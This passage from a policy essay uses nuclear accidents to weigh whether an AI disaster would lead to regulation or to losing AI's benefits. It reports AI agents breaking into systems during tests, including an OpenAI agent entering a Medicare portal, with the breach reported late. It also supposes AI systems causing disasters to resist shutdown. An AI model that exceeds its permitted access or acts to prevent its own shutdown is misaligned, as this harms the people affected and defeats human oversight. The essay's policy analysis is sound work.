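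The incident with the largest political effect happened in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the aftermath through emails released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not write to the responsible agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

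Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November the government announced a dedicated regulator and mandatory standards, with financial penalties for companies that break them. It also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. The review suggested an offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027. Albanese still called AI a "generational opportunity" and said Australia wanted to "reap the potential benefits", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026). His position is close to the complementarity view, in which regulation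 is a means of getting the benefits.

American politicians of both parties reacted within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, mostly by demanding information. The House cybersecurity committee asked for a briefing (Reuters, 2026, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*). Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Fifty-one House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). A nonprofit sued OpenAI in California over the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). By 2 December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026,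 *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

In October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the requests as the first test of the EU's enforcement powers. Formal investigations could open in December or January, and fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers break-ins that happened during tests.

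The only actual halts were OpenAI's own. It paused training of its latest models in July and again in September, and delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

So far, officials have responded with more oversight, and nothing they have announced would take AI away from its users. This is weak evidence about what a disaster would do, because nobody died in these incidents and the known damage was small. In nuclear power, a small accident turned out to be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. The 1969 accident at Lucens did not slow reactor construction worldwide, by Csereklyei's estimate, but Chernobyl caused a backlash.

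The incidents are better evidence for Russell's first premise, that serious accidents are likely enough to matter. Several leading developers lost control of agents during tests, and OpenAI often failed to notice for months.

### Whether the fear did the damage

The same history can support the opposite lesson. In February 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI on ways to make AI-written text detectable, explained in *Should GPT exist?* why he rejected calls to shut down systems like ChatGPT. He wrote that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world, but that by adding bureaucracy and raising the industry's costs, they had forced the world to burn more fossil fuels and helped create today's climate crisis.

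Aaronson concluded that people should distrust detailed and confident predictions about AI, whether hopeful or gloomy, but not that AI is harmless. He also worried that if critics called every rude chatbot reply a dangerous failure, the public would soon stop listening. He wanted to reserve such language for cases in which a system harmed someone or helped a person do harm. At the time he knew of no deaths from ChatGPT. The break-ins of 2026, which had real victims, come closer to meeting his standard.

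The investor Marc Andreessen made the argument more bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He attacked the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until its makers can show it is safe. He argued that using it against nuclear power was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society had made in his lifetime, and that slowing AI would lead to deaths.

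Austria is the clearest case for blaming fear. It finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978, months before Three Mile Island, voters narrowly decided never to switch it on. Elsewhere the argument is overstated. Activists did not cause the fall in electricity demand or the high interest rates that hurt American utilities, and the closures in Germany and Japan followed real meltdowns.

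Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He accepted the point about nuclear power and agreed that most new technologies are very good bets. But he objected to the size of the stake, drawing on the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing what share of one's money to risk on a repeated favorable bet.

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds as often as they like. If w is the chance of winning, the share to stake is

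f = 2w − 1 = 0.5

A gambler who stakes half their money each round will increase it by about 14% a round in the long run. Staking everything gives a higher expected total after ten rounds, at 58 times the starting sum compared with 9 times for staking half. But that average comes entirely from the one gambler in 18 who wins every round and ends up with 1,024 times the starting sum, while the other 17 lose everything and cannot bet again.

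Alexander thought that when a technology fails, a civilization usually loses only part of what it has, so it can learn and try again. He considered it wrong to develop a technology that could destroy the world, even when the odds look good, because doing so risks everything. But developers can avoid risking everything at once, to some extent, by making each system only a little more capable than the last and testing it before going further. Alexander's reply also depends on the odds of catastrophe. Aaronson wrote that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions, so he and Alexander disagree less about nuclear power than about how much risk AI carries and how much is tolerable.

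Alexander's reply has no force for a reader who thinks AI could never destroy the world, but Russell's argument does. Preventing an accident also prevents the overreaction to it, which is also why Pinker's complaint about overreaction doesn't defeat Russell's argument. Someone who fears heavy-handed regulation of AI has an especially strong reason to want developers to avoid a disaster that would make such regulation popular. Without Chernobyl, Italy would probably not have held its referendum in 1987, however strongly activists felt.

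Russell's argument is a good answer to Andreessen, but a public can reject a technology before any famous accident, as Zwentendorf shows. Precaution can also destroy the benefit itself, as Aaronson says it did with nuclear power. Russell's argument therefore justifies only precautions that do less harm than they prevent. OpenAI's decision to keep models off the live internet during training and testing seems to give up little, while a permanent ban on new models would give up a great deal. Supporters of either measure can cite Chernobyl, so the choice between them has to depend on how much each would reduce the risk.

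### If nobody is left to recover

People who expect AI to cause human extinction may find the comparison with Chernobyl far too mild. After Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities enclosed the ruined reactor in concrete, engineers improved other reactors of the same type, and Italy reconsidered its decision decades later. Extinction would leave nobody to rebuild the industry or reconsider a decision. Aaronson conceded that for anyone who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity, "nothing else is relevant".

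If an AI disaster caused human extinction, Russell's conclusion would still hold, but only trivially, because no one would be left to benefit from AI. That would be true even if Chernobyl had never happened. It is uncertain how likely extinction is and how much precautions would reduce the risk, and the nuclear slowdown is not evidence about either.

Counting only AI's benefits also understates the loss from human extinction. Extinction and a permanent worldwide ban on AI would both eliminate those benefits, but a ban would leave eight billion people alive. Anyone who believes extinction is a real danger therefore has a much stronger reason for safety than preserving AI's benefits.

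An existential catastrophe short of extinction might not end AI's benefits. If a small group used AI to seize permanent power, its members could keep enjoying cheap goods and good medicine while everyone else lost their freedom.

The comparison can also make people too confident about learning from mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry improved its control rooms and operator training because investigators could find out what had gone wrong. Nobody would be left to investigate an AI disaster that caused human extinction, so precautions against one would have to work without that kind of lesson.

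## Disaster as a prompt for regulation, and other nuclear comparisons

Since late 2025, Russell has said that the head of a leading AI company told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster is the best outcome anyone can hope for, because nothing less would make governments regulate AI. Russell argued in 2019 that such a disaster would take away AI's benefits, whereas the executive sees it as bringing the rules that prevent something worse.

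### The company chief's remark

Russell has not named the executive. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) gives the fullest account of the conversation. The executive saw AI development as an arms race that no company could leave, and thought only governments could end it. Russell said any chief executive who tried to slow down would lose their job. He added that without regulation, the race would lead to a much bigger disaster, the end of humanity.

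Russell suggested several forms the smaller disaster might take. A coordinated trading attack could cause a global recession, or cyberattacks could bring down communications around the world. AI could start a war by manipulating opinion, or someone could release a small engineered pandemic. People might use AI to do these things, or AI systems might do them to warn humanity against shutting them down. Russell thought any of these could kill thousands or millions of people and cost up to trillions of dollars. The upper end of that range is far worse than Chernobyl, and an engineered pandemic might not stay small.

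Russell repeated the remark in February 2026 at an NDTV summit in New Delhi. He said that nearly all the leading company chiefs had admitted there was an enormous risk to humanity, and that several had told him privately they wished they could stop. He then named only Dario Amodei of Anthropic as having said so publicly. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quoted Russell as also naming Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Russell said both men wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did.

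The remark is secondhand and anonymous, so nobody can check it. A company chief also has an interest in saying that only governments can act. The reasoning still deserves an answer. Its weakest part is the claim that nothing short of a Chernobyl would make governments act, since Australia promised an AI regulator after a break-in with minor direct effects. But an Australian regulator would not end a race among American and Chinese companies.

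Publicity for The Diary Of CEO's podcast interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) attributed to Russell the view that only a catastrophe would wake people up. But he has not advised anyone to wait for one. He told NDTV that governments should recognize the risks early. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that, at another Delhi meeting that month, he called it a "total dereliction of duty" to let companies gamble with everyone's lives.

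### The rules Russell wants

In a 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“*, Russell said that companies should have to prove that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area) is safe and benefits people. He admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. Speaking to NDTV, he suggested setting an acceptable level of risk for each kind of harm.

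He borrows the method from nuclear power. If society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, he told Whitworth, an acceptable chance of extinction would be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This implies an actual extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000:

(1/1,000) ÷ (1/100,000,000) = 100,000

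A total risk of 10%, spread over a century, would be roughly 0.1% a year. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports a larger gap. Russell compared an acceptable risk of 1 in 100 million with the 1 in 10 that some company chiefs acknowledge, which is 10 million times higher. If the acceptable risk is per year, he was comparing a yearly figure with what is probably a total.

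The gap is enormous on either calculation, but company chiefs' estimates of extinction risk are guesses. Engineers at least calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and the actual record is still much worse than 1 in 10 million. The three famous accidents melted five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. An AI regulator who demanded a risk estimate would have even less reason to trust it.

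For enforcement, Russell's best hope is AI chips that check whether software is safe before running it. Such chips could in principle block models that people had already downloaded, which a ban on an app cannot do. But older chips would still run unsafe software, and someone would first have to work out how a chip could recognize safe software, which Russell called a challenge.

### Hinton's Chernobyl and Wooldridge's Hindenburg

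*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a Guardian interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said "we'll see Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027. He imagined an AI-powered attack on energy systems that caused a massive brownout. He said people could recover from it, but it would make world leaders other than Trump take notice.

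Hinton does not think regulation has to wait for a disaster. Later that month he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow AI development now.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, fears the opposite result. He compares AI to the airship, which he says was "a dead technology" after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports that he attributes the risk to unbearable commercial pressure to release a promising technology before it has been properly tested. The possible disasters he describes include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that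 brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems, and reports that he thinks such a failure could permanently damage public trust.

Wooldridge's argument is very close to the one Russell made in 2019, but Wooldridge calls chatbots "glorified spreadsheets", so his version does not depend on machines becoming more capable than people. It might persuade someone who finds talk of superintelligence absurd.

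The airship is also a more extreme precedent than nuclear power, because passenger airships never recovered. But they were already in trouble. Britain had given up on them after the R101 crashed in 1930, and the US Navy had lost three large airships in crashes by 1935. Airplanes would soon do the same job faster, and Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. A disaster can end the use of a technology more easily when customers have a good substitute. For many uses of AI, the main substitute is paying a person to do the work, which is slower and often costs far more.

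### When both uses of Chernobyl hold

Whether a disaster destroys AI's benefits, prevents something worse, or does both depends on how governments respond.

| Response to the disaster | AI's benefits | Danger of something worse |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | Mostly kept | Unchanged |
| Rules aimed at the danger | Mostly kept | Lower |
| Broad ban | Mostly lost | Lower while the ban lasts |
| Restrictions that miss the danger | Partly lost | Unchanged |

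If governments respond to a disaster with a broad ban, Russell's 2019 argument and the executive's remark are both right, because the world would lose most of what AI could offer and also escape a worse catastrophe. The two claims compare the disaster with different alternatives. Russell compared it with a world in which developers took precautions and the accident never happened, while the executive compares it with a race that nobody stops. A person can consistently prefer early precautions to a disaster followed by rules, and prefer such a disaster to extinction.

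But the better the rules after a disaster, the weaker the 2019 argument, because good rules would let people keep using AI. The executive's view also assumes that AI could cause something much worse than Chernobyl. Someone who cares only about AI's benefits and thinks extinction is impossible has no reason to see anything good in the disaster.

People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a disaster that is bad enough to change policy but small enough to survive. One reason to doubt that we can rely on a warning shot is that people might disagree about what happened. The cause of the fire at Chernobyl was unmistakable, but after Hinton's brownout, investigators might need months to establish whether an AI agent had acted alone or criminals had used it. If criminals were responsible, governments might strengthen the power grid's defenses and not regulate AI developers.

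Even an unmistakable disaster may not produce strong rules. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet countries negotiated for more than three years before they adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, and the United States stayed out.

Governments might also act quickly and badly. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and rival company heads soon agreed. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) took the sudden agreement as a bad sign, arguing in *AIpocalypse Now* that once everyone is talking about an issue, the chance of a rational decision usually falls to zero. This is an exaggeration, but Germany's reversal on nuclear power within three days of Fukushima illustrates his point. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took Anthropic's warning seriously but objected to using it as a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with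 China. Rules that companies help write in an emergency could easily have both effects.

### What followed the nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry's best safety reform followed the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant, grades the plant, and shows the grades to the heads of the other utilities. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president wrote to the board of the company that owned the plant, blaming the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

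American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. This supports the complementarity view, since a well-run plant is both safer and more productive. INPO was not the only cause of the improvement, because electricity deregulation also encouraged owners to run their plants better. Better operation did not restart reactor construction, so Three Mile Island led to both better safety and lost growth.

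Chernobyl was far worse, but the international rules that followed it were weaker. Governments agreed within five months on a treaty requiring countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which arranges for engineers to inspect one another's plants. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it took effect in 1996, ten years after the accident. Countries that join must report on their safety measures and answer one another's questions, but they face no penalty for falling short.

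Before the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan had already joined the convention, and the plant's owner belonged to WANO. After the meltdowns, Switzerland proposed adding stricter design requirements to the convention itself, but in 2015 its members settled for a non-binding declaration instead.

This record supports part of the executive's claim, because accidents did prompt reforms that years of warnings had not, but it does not show that a bigger disaster brings better rules. INPO could act quickly because it dealt with one country's utilities and had a strong regulator behind it, while the convention needed the consent of many governments. AI is changing so fast that a ten-year wait for a weak treaty would be a poor result.

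A warning shot also helps only if the people who could act on it hear about it. In 1975, fuel melted in a Chernobyl-type reactor near Leningrad. Soviet officials kept the accident largely secret, even from operators of similar plants, who learned little from it. AI companies might likewise keep near-disasters quiet, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach suggests.

### Why one company's accident harms them all

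American utilities agreed to let INPO inspect them because each could suffer for another's mistakes. The public does not distinguish between well-run and badly run reactors, and a regulator who learns of a flaw at one plant may order changes at all of them. Since 1975, federal law has also made every reactor owner contribute if one owner's accident costs more than its insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer required its members to join INPO.

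The same problem could lead AI developers to take too little care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident at any of five companies would cost each of them $10 billion in lost business. One company can spend $1 billion to lower its chance of causing an accident by five percentage points. On average, this saves the company $0.5 billion, which is less than it spends, but it saves the five companies $2.5 billion in total. All of them would gain if every company took the precaution, but none has a financial reason to take it alone.

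*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to the companies that build the most capable AI. An "AI Three Mile Island", as Trout calls it, would damage the whole industry's reputation. Other factors discourage care: a company may lack the money to pay for the worst harm it could cause, its rivals benefit from safety research it pays for, all of them are racing for market share, and founders tend to be overconfident.

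Insurance can make an industry less safe, because a company that does not bear its own losses may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer can also inspect its customers, charge the careless more or refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. Insurance makes an industry safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout thinks they could for AI if a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, covered the few major developers against catastrophes. The companies won't set this up by themselves, so governments would have to require the insurance. Trout would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

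Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. The proposal is a good answer to the shared-reputation problem, and governments could adopt it before any disaster. But American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and lost little by showing one another their weaknesses. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to open their work to an insurer their rivals partly owned. The insurer would also have very few past accidents to base its prices on, and insurance cannot deter extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim.

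### Other nuclear analogies

Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology are thinking of weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Russell's 2019 argument is closest to the last group because it concerns civilian power plants and whether the public will tolerate them.

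Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951, governments shocked by the atomic bomb took seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The most famous was the American Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Even a shock that great did not produce an agreement, and Krasodomski's worry about entrenching American companies suggests that an AI treaty could fail for the same reason.

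Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any of them from seeking dominance through superintelligence. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would share AI's benefits widely while restricting chip supplies to countries that refuse to join. Stafford and colleagues modeled a technology race and found that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result is also a problem for Russell's argument, which assumes that precautions reduce risk.

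The best-known institutional proposal is an "IAEA for AI", which OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Hatz cites critics who reply that software is much harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that AI has countless ordinary uses. These critics also say that experts disagree about AI's risks and that the technology is changing fast and unpredictably. An agency with the IAEA's powers would also do less for safety than the name suggests, because the IAEA advises countries on reactor safety but cannot order a dangerous reactor to close.

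Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics expect too much similarity. An analogy can supply concepts for describing a rivalry and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. It can also show what would not work. If a nuclear policy succeeded only because inspectors could count fuel rods, a similar AI policy would need a substitute for that check.

This is a fair defense of using nuclear history to generate ideas, but Russell's 2019 argument used that history to predict that people would reject AI after a disaster, and the prediction depends on the two technologies being similar. Software is hard to detect, which counts against an IAEA for AI. It also counts against Russell's prediction, because even a frightened public could not easily stop the use of software that its government can't detect.
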